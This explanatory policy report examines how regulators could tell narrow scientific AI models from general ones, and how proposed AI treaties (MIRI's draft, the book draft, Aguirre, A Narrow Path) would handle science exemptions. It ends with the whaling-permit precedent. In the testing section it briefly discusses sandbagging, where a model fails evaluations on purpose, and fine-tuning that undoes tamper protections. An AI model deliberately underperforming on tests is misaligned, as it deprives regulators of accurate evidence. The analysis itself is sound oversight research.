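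*G* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 models without chat training. The researchers then compared the models' ranking by *G* with their ranking on each safety test, treating a correlation below 40% as low. Ordinary tests of ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

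Researchers have measured how closely models' scores on safety tests correlate with their general ability, and a regulator could do the same with a chemistry test. A high correlation would mean that, among the models compared, the chemistry test mostly tracks general ability. One of the safety tests is close to a chemistry test because it covers knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. Its correlation with general ability was −81.1%. The figure is negative because the researchers gave higher marks for knowing less, so models with more general ability tended to know more of the chemistry.

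Newer data support the same conclusion. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of 39 benchmarks, found that the first component captured about half the variance. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the largest weight on that component. So when a language model gets better at science questions, it has usually got better at most other things too.

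A correlation describes a test and a group of models, though, so it can't show whether one particular model is narrow. For that, the regulator has to compare the model's chemistry score with its general score. Suppose ordinary language models average 50 on every test in the example, with a standard deviation of 20, and the four fields outside chemistry have equal weights of 0.5. Before the upgrade, the model's general score is

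*G* = 0.5 × (−2 − 1.75 − 2 − 2) ≈ −3.9.

After the upgrade it is 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0.25 + 0) ≈ 0.1, while the rescaled chemistry score has risen only from 1.5 to 1.75. The upgrade has turned a specialist model into a general model of average ability that is also very good at chemistry.

Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with real models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical model that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

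1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark values and estimates *C* again from the tests in one field. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with 160 overall. Epoch AI publishes such figures for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. There is no chemistry version, but users can assemble their own.

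Real general models are also somewhat lopsided. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) gives one example, though the mathematics scores for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. A gap of a few points is therefore not evidence that a model is narrow. A point also has no fixed meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on capability scales, argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on Epoch AI's index, as they do for IQ. A rule that allowed an exempt model to gain ten points, for example, might allow a small change in capability at one end of the scale and a large one at the other.

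It is also unclear why the common factor exists. Epoch AI suggests that either a single underlying ability makes models better at everything, or companies pay to develop each skill separately because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for separate skills in a weak second component, on which several Claude models stand out as good at agent tasks and less good at advanced mathematics.

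Millidge also thinks that skills are mostly separate, but benchmark scores can't show whether this is true, because nearly all of them come from models whose developers wanted them to be good at many things. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones.

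### Separating generality from ability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, wanted a measure of breadth that doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. No system with limited resources can solve every problem, so they call a system fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that it solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

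*Ψ* = ∫₀^∞ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

A system's generality is 1 divided by the spread of the curve that plots its success rate against task difficulty. The spread is small if the system solves nearly everything up to a certain difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it, and large if successes and failures are mixed at every level.

For example, two systems can both have an average score of 0.625 while failing in different ways. One does well on easy tasks and fails at hard ones. The other fails at some tasks of every difficulty because there is one subject it can't do at all. A curve of score against task difficulty shows this difference, which the average hides.

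Suppose each of the chemistry model's tests has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. Across all five fields, the old version solves 36% of the easy questions, 26% of the medium ones and 13% of the hard ones. It solves chemistry questions at every level and fails most of the rest, so its curve is low and fairly flat. The upgraded version solves 96%, 59% and 19%. If each level is one unit wide, capability rises from 0.75 to 1.74. Generality also rises, because the success rate now falls steeply as questions get harder.

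This measure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the regulator used only chemistry questions, the old model might look very general. A high generality score also isn't alarming in itself, since an assistant that can do a wide range of simple tasks but no harder ones would get one. In one comparison on letter-series puzzles, a person had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program. An exemption would have to be based on both generality and capability.

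### A proposed test for the EU

Hernández-Orallo later helped to design a test for the EU's legal definition of a general-purpose model. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, though it isn't Commission policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Exclude any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, speech or worked examples.
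2. Test the others on attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.
3. For each of these, find the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. Average the levels, or count how many of them pass a threshold.

The levels come from a set of over 16,000 questions that a language model rated for difficulty. Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3 and one in 100,000 could solve a task at level 5. Nobody can test enough people to measure the upper levels directly, so researchers would have to extrapolate them.

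Burden and colleagues tried the procedure on 15 language models. The averages ran from 0.57 for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 5.33 for o1. Eight models would count as general with a threshold of 3.5, four with 4.0, and only o1 with 4.5. The kind of average used makes little difference. They think 4.0 fits people's intuitions and say it captures GPT-4o, but GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averages 4.13.

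A threshold like this reflects a model's overall strength more than its breadth. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation about almost anything, yet its average is only 2.30. If a score below 4.0 were enough for a narrow exemption, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model in the study would both qualify. An exemption should therefore require more than a low average. It should require positive evidence that a model is narrow, such as a very large gap between its scores in its own field and its scores in all others.

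In the chemistry example, suppose the four levels are 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 2.3 before the upgrade and 3.8, 4.2, 4.0 and 4.4 after it. The average rises from 1.6 to 4.1. The upgraded model counts as general if the threshold is 4.0 but not if it is 4.25.

Another study for the Joint Research Centre asks when a modified model has changed so much that it counts as a new one. It recommends adding up the absolute changes in the four levels:

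*d* = |3.8 − 1.2| + |4.2 − 1.4| + |4.0 − 1.5| + |4.4 − 2.3| = 10.

This helps detect gradual drift. If a company makes ten small upgrades and none of them lowers any level, the ten distances add up to the distance between the first version and the last. A regulator that compared each new version with the one it originally exempted would catch the accumulated change, even if each upgrade looked trivial. The regulator should probably count only increases, since a model that loses abilities also moves away from the original.

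The study sets no threshold. It finds that no current technique can predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and suggests that one is unlikely to arrive soon. The regulator would have to retest the model after each substantial upgrade.

### Training a model further to test it

A score shows what a model does now, but a model can also be a short step away from doing much more. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) quotes, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A test after adaptation applies this idea to narrowness. The tester picks a field outside the model's own, sets a target score, and trains the model until it gets there. One way to express the result is

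*R* = (compute needed to bring this model to the target) / (compute needed to bring a new, untrained model to the target).

An *R* close to 1 means the model brings almost nothing useful to the new field, while an *R* close to 0 means it was already nearly competent there.

Suppose the target is a score of 50% in law. The old chemistry model might need 60% of the compute that a new model would, because it can already process written language. The upgraded model needs no training because it already scores 50%. If the company then trains the upgraded model to give bad answers outside chemistry so that it can keep its exemption, the scores in law, programming, history and economics fall to their old values, but a short round of fine-tuning raises them again.

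| Measure | Before | After | After, with other skills suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General score outside chemistry (ordinary model = 0) | −3.9, narrow | 0.1, general | −3.9, narrow |
| Capability and generality | 0.75 and low, narrow | 1.74 and higher, general | 0.78 and low, narrow |
| Average level, with a threshold of 4.0 | 1.6, narrow | 4.1, general | About 1.6, narrow |
| Compute to reach 50% in law, compared with a new model | 60%, narrow | 0%, general | 0.01%, general |

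Only the adaptation test exposes the suppressed skills. The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem occurs in real models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing methods of protecting models against tampering, within several hundred steps or fewer. This can happen by accident. For example, circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic, but the protection quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned such a model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

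In an adaptation test, *R* depends on the field, the target, the training data and the tester's skill, and a company could dispute each of them. The tester must also be able to train the model, which a company may not want to allow. But adaptation tests at least work for AlphaFold. Engineers would have to rebuild it to do legal work, so its *R* for law would be close to 1.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

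If suppressed skills come back so easily, a developer might do better never to teach them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents containing two or more terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The checking took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

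The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed topic, they did no better than chance when each possible answer was scored separately. They did somewhat better when the prompt listed all the options together, perhaps because they had learned shortcuts for multiple-choice tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers about the removed topic for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had relied on suppressing the knowledge afterwards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

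This is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than suppression, but the attack was small. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. The experiment doesn't show what a well-funded company could do with 100 times as much training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge instead, and dropped individual tokens as well as whole documents. Dropping tokens reduced medical ability by the same amount while doing less damage to other abilities. Filtering also worked better in larger models. For the largest, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine, which means roughly that the model needs 7,000 times as much compute to reach the same level. This is encouraging for future models, although the largest model tested was only about 100 times the size of the smallest.

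Both experiments removed one topic from a general model. A narrow exemption requires nearly the reverse, removing almost everything except one topic, which is hard if the model has to read papers. Filtering seems better suited to Millidge's proposal, which forbids only AI research. A biology company could leave machine-learning papers out of its training data. Token filtering might even let it drop only the passages about neural networks from a paper on proteins.

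Neither experiment shows that this would work. Facts about pathogens are easier to isolate than the ability to do AI research, which draws on programming, mathematics and experimental design. A biology model may need all three for its own work.

A filtered model can also answer questions about a removed topic if it is given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the removed topic, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. A chemistry agent with web access could similarly read about subjects its developer had left out. Burden and colleagues say that testers should decide in advance which tools a model may use. For an exemption, those should include any tools that customers will have.

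### Models and methods that the tests miss

Burden and colleagues' first step correctly excludes AlphaFold, which can't take a law exam, from the general category. Evo 2, a DNA model, is harder to classify. Burden and colleagues count worked examples as a form of instruction, and Evo 2 can learn simple rules from examples written in DNA letters, so it might pass the first step. Evaluators would then have to write reasoning tests using only the four letters of DNA.

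The common-factor method has a similar problem with missing scores. In its component analysis, Epoch AI fills in a model's missing scores with values from models that scored similarly on other tests. That is reasonable for general models, but if a chemistry model had taken only science tests, its law score would come from general models that did equally well in science. The calculation would then assume the breadth that the regulator was trying to measure. Epoch AI includes only models with at least eight scores, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

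Bad tests can make a model look broader or narrower than it is. A model can look broader if the questions have leaked into its training data or if the test is poorly written. On the four-option test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%. They had to remove the questions that models could answer without reading them.

A developer with a narrow exemption wants its model to score low outside the exempt field, so it has a reason to make the model fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers usually worry about leaked questions instead, because most developers want high scores. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled access to the tests, fresh questions and small changes in wording. These measures should catch memorised answers but won't reliably catch a model that fails every version of a question, so the regulator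 would also need adaptation tests.

With those tests and a cooperative developer, a regulator could probably detect a change as large as the one in the example. A rise from about 10% to about 50% in four fields would show up under any sensible choice of weights. The measures are much less useful for a model that reads and writes about several neighbouring sciences, because whether it counts as narrow depends on thresholds that nobody has justified yet.

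They also can't detect useful training methods such as GRPO.

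## Exemptions in proposed treaties and pauses, and who would police them

Testing a model can't reveal that its developers have invented a useful training method, so a treaty meant to stop general AI may have to restrict research as well as models. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that restricts both, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an example for governments to work from, admit that they aren't well versed in international law, and call its numbers guesses.

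The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would make decisions unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as granting exemptions and deciding which research to restrict. The council would appoint the body's Director-General, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

### Limits on training

| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
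|---|---|
| Up to 1e22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 1e24 FLOP | Banned unless the project has an exemption |
| Post-training above 1e23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits depend on training compute, regardless of how general the model is. AlphaFold 2 took under 1e22 FLOP to train, so its developers would not have needed permission. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 took about 1.1e24 FLOP, so it would have needed an exemption. A chatbot trained with 9e23 FLOP would be far more general than ESM3 but would need only ordinary approval.

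The lowest threshold would affect many scientists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 1e22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 1e24 in two years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A university group that trained a protein model on such a cluster for more than a week would therefore need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors.

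The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. This matters because many scientific models start out as general ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory used about 8.4e23 FLOP of text training to turn Qwen into Intern-S1, more than eight times the post-training limit. Exemptions can lift the 1e24 limit, but the draft doesn't make clear whether they can also lift the post-training limit. None of these rules would affect small training runs. For example, fine-tuning a model on 47,000 worked solutions, as Huan and colleagues did, takes far less than 1e22 FLOP.

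### Approval and exemptions

A training run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would go through four steps:

1. The country reports the run to the technical body, hands over the training code and a compute estimate, and gives its staff supervised access to the data.
2. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, which the technical body maintains.
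3. Both inspectors approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

The draft's commentary contradicts step 3 by describing these runs as needing a report but no approval. This description is probably left over from an earlier version. The article itself requires written approval, and MIRI's summary confirms this.

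The article doesn't list the grounds on which an inspector may refuse. An American inspector could block a Chinese cancer model to protect an American company, or the reverse. The other country could complain to the Executive Council, but the council can't act unless both countries agree, so the run would stay blocked. Because either country can block a run, it is hard to pass off a general model as a scientific one, but real scientific work can also easily be blocked.

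The Director-General can exempt whole activities that seem safe. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and allows for others. An exemption could let a project exceed 1e24 FLOP under supervision, or give projects between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP a presumption of approval. The United States or China could veto any exemption.

These exemptions depend on what the model is for. "Medical technology" could mean a program that finds tumours in X-rays, or a language model that reads patients' records, searches the literature and answers questions. Such a language model could probably write software as well. The draft has no measure of narrowness to separate the two. A careful Director-General could refuse to exempt the language model, but the wording would not require it. The exemptions also have no end date.

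### The test for research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because a limit on compute weakens as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, four years from now, 1e24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8e25 FLOP today. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

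Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- Training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs.
- Training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or get around the compute limits.
- Research on forms of AI other than machine learning.
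- Better AI chips and better ways to make them.

Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, materials science or climate modelling, remains unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This exemption covers most of what people want from one for science, and it depends on the research's results rather than its label. A chemistry project that improved general AI would lose its protection.

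The draft states the test in two ways. One paragraph protects research that doesn't advance general abilities "toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and the next protects research that doesn't advance them, without mentioning a level. A method that made weak chatbots a little better might pass the first version and fail the second. MIRI, which supports the draft, lists scientific discovery among the permitted narrow applications in its informal summary but leaves out the condition. A ministry could do the same when it explains the rule to laboratories.

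A research division within the technical body would sort restricted work into "Controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "Banned" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Every member country would have a representative in the division. The division could change the categories when it learned something new or when a researcher asked, and the Director-General could do so immediately if waiting would be a security risk. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

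Under the draft agreement, a developer that breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence, but research is legal unless it falls into a restricted category. Article VIII doesn't state who has to prove that research is restricted, though the wording suggests the technical body would. This makes the test hard to apply, because showing what a method will do for general AI usually requires trying it on general AI.

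The approved list partly solves this problem. In runs above 1e22 FLOP, developers can't use a new technique until the technical body adds it to the list, so any doubt about the technique keeps it out. But the list also keeps out new methods that are useful only in science. Scher and colleagues write in the 2026 conference version of their paper that any novel method in such a run would be evidence of restricted research. A biologist who invented a better way to represent protein shapes and used it in such a run would therefore be suspected of restricted research, even though Article VIII encourages the work. She could avoid this by asking the technical body to list her method first, but the body would have no deadline for answering.

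### Auditors in the laboratory

Article IX suggests that the United States and China could enforce the restrictions on research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside some organisations. The draft's examples of organisations that might need auditors are those that used to do AI research and those with projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". An organisation building a language model that plans chemistry experiments and writes its own code would be an obvious candidate for auditing.

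An embedded auditor could notice a method while people were still discussing it, which is too early for a compute limit or a test of the finished model to catch it. But the auditor would have to understand the method well enough to see its other uses, and would be reading the unpublished ideas of another country's scientists. A drug company might reasonably worry about who else would see those ideas.

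Scher and colleagues think governments could track a significant share of the top AI researchers, because there are few of them. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. These estimates cover only AI research. The draft encourages biologists and chemists to train their own models, and the more of them do, the more people work close to the restricted area.

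Each country would also set up an agency to tell researchers where the limits are, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Such reporting suits science projects well because their researchers may not intend to improve general AI, but it works only if they recognise what they have found.

Once the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council has to be unanimous, so the United States and China, the two most important countries, could each block an inspection of its own laboratories. Both would still have their intelligence services, and the agreement would let a member impose sanctions, sabotage computers or, as a last resort, use force to stop work towards superintelligence. These would be drastic responses to a disagreement about whether a project is really biology.

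### The book's version

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related draft treaty with the same compute limits. Under Article IV, developers would report planned runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP to an international agency, and could start if it didn't respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked, though countries could appeal against excessive delays. The article has no list of approved techniques.

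In the book's draft, exemptions would need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General can grant one without a vote, and it stands unless a council member vetoes it. If officials do nothing under the book's draft, an ordinary training run goes ahead but an exemption fails. If they do nothing under MIRI's, the run can't start, but an exemption that the Director-General has granted takes effect. The book's rule is stricter about science exemptions in this respect, although a large council could outvote a country that wanted to block one.

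The bigger difference is in the rules on research. *Article VIII* of the book's draft restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models, however small, if it raises their abilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. No clause protects research on specific applications, so a scientist whose method also helped frontier models couldn't defend it by saying she had developed it for chemistry. This leaves much less room for research to drift into general AI development, but it could also restrict a great deal of harmless work on making scientific software run faster.

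Like MIRI's version, Article IX of the book's draft suggests auditors for projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research, but these auditors would come from the international agency instead of from the United States and China. That might make them more acceptable to a laboratory in India or France, but the American and Chinese governments would have less reason to trust their findings.

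### GRPO

GRPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek developed for its mathematics model and later used to train R1. At six operations per parameter per token, the mathematics model's main training took

6 × 7 billion × 500 billion = 2.1e22 FLOP.

This is above 1e22, so under the MIRI draft both inspectors would have had to approve it. They would have found ordinary training on web pages and code, with no sign of GRPO, which was used only at the end.

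The reinforcement learning was much smaller. DeepSeek's researchers used about 144,000 questions and 64 answers to each, or 9.2 million answers. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, and each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to train on, one pass through the questions takes

8 × 7 billion × 9.2 billion ≈ 5e20 FLOP.

This is a twentieth of 1e22. The draft defines post-training as a separate training run, so the team could have tried GRPO without reporting it or using a listed technique. It would take about nine hours on 16 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Real reinforcement learning is slower, because writing answers uses the chips inefficiently, but a small group could still manage it.

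That leaves Article VIII. Before the work started, a reviewer could have learned that the algorithm needed no second network, only several answers to a question and a score for each. None of this is specific to mathematics, so the reviewer could have seen that the algorithm might be used for other subjects. Nobody could have known whether it would work at all, or on a much larger model. Even when DeepSeek published it, the evidence was a gain of about five points on a set of competition problems. A reviewer would probably have judged it neither a "significant" step towards superintelligence nor a "dramatic" saving.

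The approved list would have given the technical body another chance to rule on GRPO after publication, because developers would have needed its permission to use the method in any run above 1e22 FLOP. The body could have waited for more evidence, so this seems a better time to decide than before the research. The list would not have stopped people from using GRPO in smaller runs, or from keeping it ready in case the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training at about 4e24 FLOP, so a new model of that size would be illegal with or without GRPO.

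The answer is simpler under the book's draft. Scher and colleagues define methods used to create frontier models to include reinforcement-learning algorithms. If that phrase means the same in the book's draft, GRPO would count as restricted research because it makes reinforcement learning more efficient.

### AlphaEvolve

Projects that use AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for improving programs, are easier to judge in advance because the user has to write a program that scores the results. An auditor could read the scoring program before the search began and see whether the project aimed to reduce errors in DNA sequencing or to train Gemini faster, which would make it a general AI project. The auditor could not tell how much there was to gain until the search was run.

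The MIRI draft would still allow some of the work on Gemini, because AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time is not a dramatic improvement. About 110 savings of that size would match an average year of progress in methods, and the draft doesn't specify whether a regulator should add up small improvements. The draft would treat the circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed for Google's next AI chip more strictly, since its clause on chip design covers any improvement. The book's draft would restrict both the training work and the circuit.

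Some projects would remain hard to classify. A mathematician might ask AlphaEvolve for a faster way to multiply matrices only because the problem interests her. She and the auditor would both know that a faster method could make AI training cheaper, but neither would know whether it would run well on real chips.

AlphaEvolve also works by running an existing model, so the limits on training don't apply. Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. When they wrote the draft, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable of contributing much to superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement.

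### A large protein model

The hypothetical protein model from the comparison of laws, with 100 billion parameters and trained on a trillion protein tokens, would take 6e23 FLOP and need the inspectors' approval. The inspectors could check much in advance, including the training data and that the model could produce only amino acid sequences. Article VIII would protect the research as drug discovery. If the model's design was new, the developer's main worry would be the approved list.

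Later training could reveal or create broader abilities. The DNA model Evo 2, for example, turned out to be able to learn simple rules from examples. The draft would bar the protein company from adding a trillion tokens of English text to its finished model, because this would take another 6e23 FLOP, six times the limit on post-training. The company could add 100 billion tokens, which would take 6e22 FLOP, but it would have to report the run, and the inspectors would see the text. The draft is therefore quite good at catching large steps toward broader abilities.

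The draft is worse at catching small steps. For a model of this size, 1e22 FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens. The company could repeatedly add that much text without reporting it, because the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs. Article VIII restricts training methods designed to evade the limits, which might cover a company that split its training on purpose, but it would be much harder to accuse a company of evasion if it added a little text each year because its biologists asked for it.

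| Project | What a reviewer could know beforehand | What only the results would show | MIRI draft | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | It needs only answers and scores, in any subject | Whether it works, and on large models | Probably allowed at first, but not in large runs until listed | Restricted |
| AlphaEvolve for DNA sequencing | The scoring program measures sequencing errors | How much it helps | Allowed | Probably allowed |
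| AlphaEvolve for Gemini | The scoring program measures training speed | How much it saves | Small savings probably allowed | Restricted |
| Large protein model | Data, design, compute and type of output | Unexpected abilities | Allowed with approval | Allowed if the agency doesn't object |

### Caps and liability

Scientific models would rarely need an exemption under Aguirre's rules, which would cap training at 1e27 FLOP and running a model at 1e20 operations per second. The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The biology model Evo 2 used about 1/400 of it, so developers could train much larger biology models without reaching the cap.

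Whether a system is narrow also affects its developer's liability under his rules. He reserves strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The liability would also be joint and several, so an injured person could recover the whole amount from any one of the companies responsible. Developers in the safe harbour would still face ordinary liability.

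A court would therefore decide whether the system was narrow, usually after somebody had been hurt. By then it would have much better evidence than an inspector has before training, including what customers did with the model, what the company promised in its advertising and what its engineers wrote to each other. The company would presumably have to show that the safe harbour applied, which would be hard if it called the model a chemistry tool in court but had sold it as an office assistant.

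A court would act too late to prevent a catastrophe, and Aguirre relies on the caps and on approval before release for the worst cases. Liability can prevent harm only if companies fear it, and their insurers and lawyers would have to guess how a court would classify a model. Liability also does little to control methods, because Aguirre's rules apply to systems and computing power. The DeepSeek researchers who published GRPO would not have broken them.

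### Licences

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The plan would ban AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape the environment its developers run it in. Other models would have to be bounded and predictable, and those above a certain size would need a licence. National regulators, independent of politicians, would enforce these rules. Developers would have to make a safety case before releasing a model. A regulator could halt training, permanently revoke a licence and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company.

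The requirement that models be bounded acts partly as a narrow exemption, because narrow models can meet it more easily. AlphaFold's developers could easily show what it can't do, since it outputs only molecular structures. The developers of a language model for chemistry would have to rule out abilities that nobody had tested for. Because developers must show that their models are bounded, a regulator who was unsure could refuse approval.

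The ban on AI that improves other AI would cause more trouble for science if regulators took it literally. AlphaEvolve improved both Gemini and DeepConsensus, the narrow model for DNA sequencing, and a literal ban would stop both projects. To allow the DeepConsensus work, a regulator would need an exception for improving narrow models, and would then have to decide which models are narrow. The ban wouldn't cover GRPO, however, because people invented it.

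### Monitoring data and practice tasks

To enforce Millidge's ban on training models for AI research, a regulator would have to monitor the datasets and practice tasks used in large training runs. The MIRI draft would already give inspectors much of the access this requires. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body could check training data to make sure nobody was training models to automate AI research.

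A MIRI inspector with that access can refuse a run for any reason, but Millidge's regulator would presumably have to find AI research in the data. That is fairly easy if the tasks involve training other models, and hard if they involve writing better software for analysing proteins. The regulator would also have to keep checking, because a company could add new tasks during a run. The same checks would have missed GRPO, because the practice tasks were ordinary mathematics problems and the new part was the algorithm.

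Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggested a looser arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps separates exempt science from other AI work. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to notice something like GRPO, but they would need a rule for what to do about it.

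### Who decides, and when

Some entries in this table follow from the authors' rules and aren't spelled out in their proposals.

| Design | Who decides | When | Evidence | Burden of proof | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, training | Two inspectors; the Director-General for exemptions | Before training | Code, data and compute | Developer | Worrying abilities during training, or new limits |
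| MIRI draft, research | The technical body's research division | Before or during the work | Researchers' questions, interviews and auditors | Probably the technical body | New information or a request |
| Book's draft, training | International agency; two-thirds of the council for exemptions | Before training | Code, data and compute | Developer has to report, but silence counts as approval | Worrying abilities during training, or new limits |
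| Aguirre | Regulators, then courts | Before training or release, and after harm | Compute, safety case and actual use | Mostly the developer | A stronger system or a lawsuit |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators | Before training and release | Safety case | Developer | A breach of the licence |
| Millidge | A regulator with access to training data | Throughout training | Datasets and practice tasks | Probably the regulator | AI research tasks in the data |

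The MIRI draft also provides for tests of finished models, and the technical body would use the results to decide whether to change its compute limits and research categories. This would help if, say, protein models as a class were becoming broader than expected. But the draft doesn't state that a model loses its exemption if the tests show that it has become general, and it doesn't require the developer to report such a change. A company that trained an exempt medical model and then discovered that it was also good at programming could keep using it, at least until the company wanted to train it again.

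## How other treaties have policed exemptions for science

Some treaties have had exemptions for science for decades. Scher and colleagues expect countries that enforce MIRI's draft AI agreement to draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. This report adds a comparison with whaling, which is useful because an international court had to decide whether a country's science justified the whaling it did under an exemption.

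### Whaling under research permits

The whaling convention of 1946 lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the numbers and conditions itself. The hunt is then exempt from the rest of the convention, and the whalers may sell the meat. An international committee of scientists reviews the plans but can only comment on them.

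In 1982, the convention's members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and the next season began killing minke whales in the Antarctic under research permits. It killed more than 6,700 of them over the 18 years of this first programme, according to the summary of the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). In 2005, Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, without waiting for the scientists' final review of the first. Australia sued Japan in 2010.

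Australia proposed four criteria for scientific research, including peer review and a rule against killing whales if other methods would work. The court thought these described well-designed research rather than what the convention's words require, but it didn't offer its own definition. It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and didn't try to work out what Japanese officials really wanted. Japan could have other motives, and could sell meat to pay for the research, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

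The court compared Japan's targets with what the whalers did.

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 a year for several seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons combined |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

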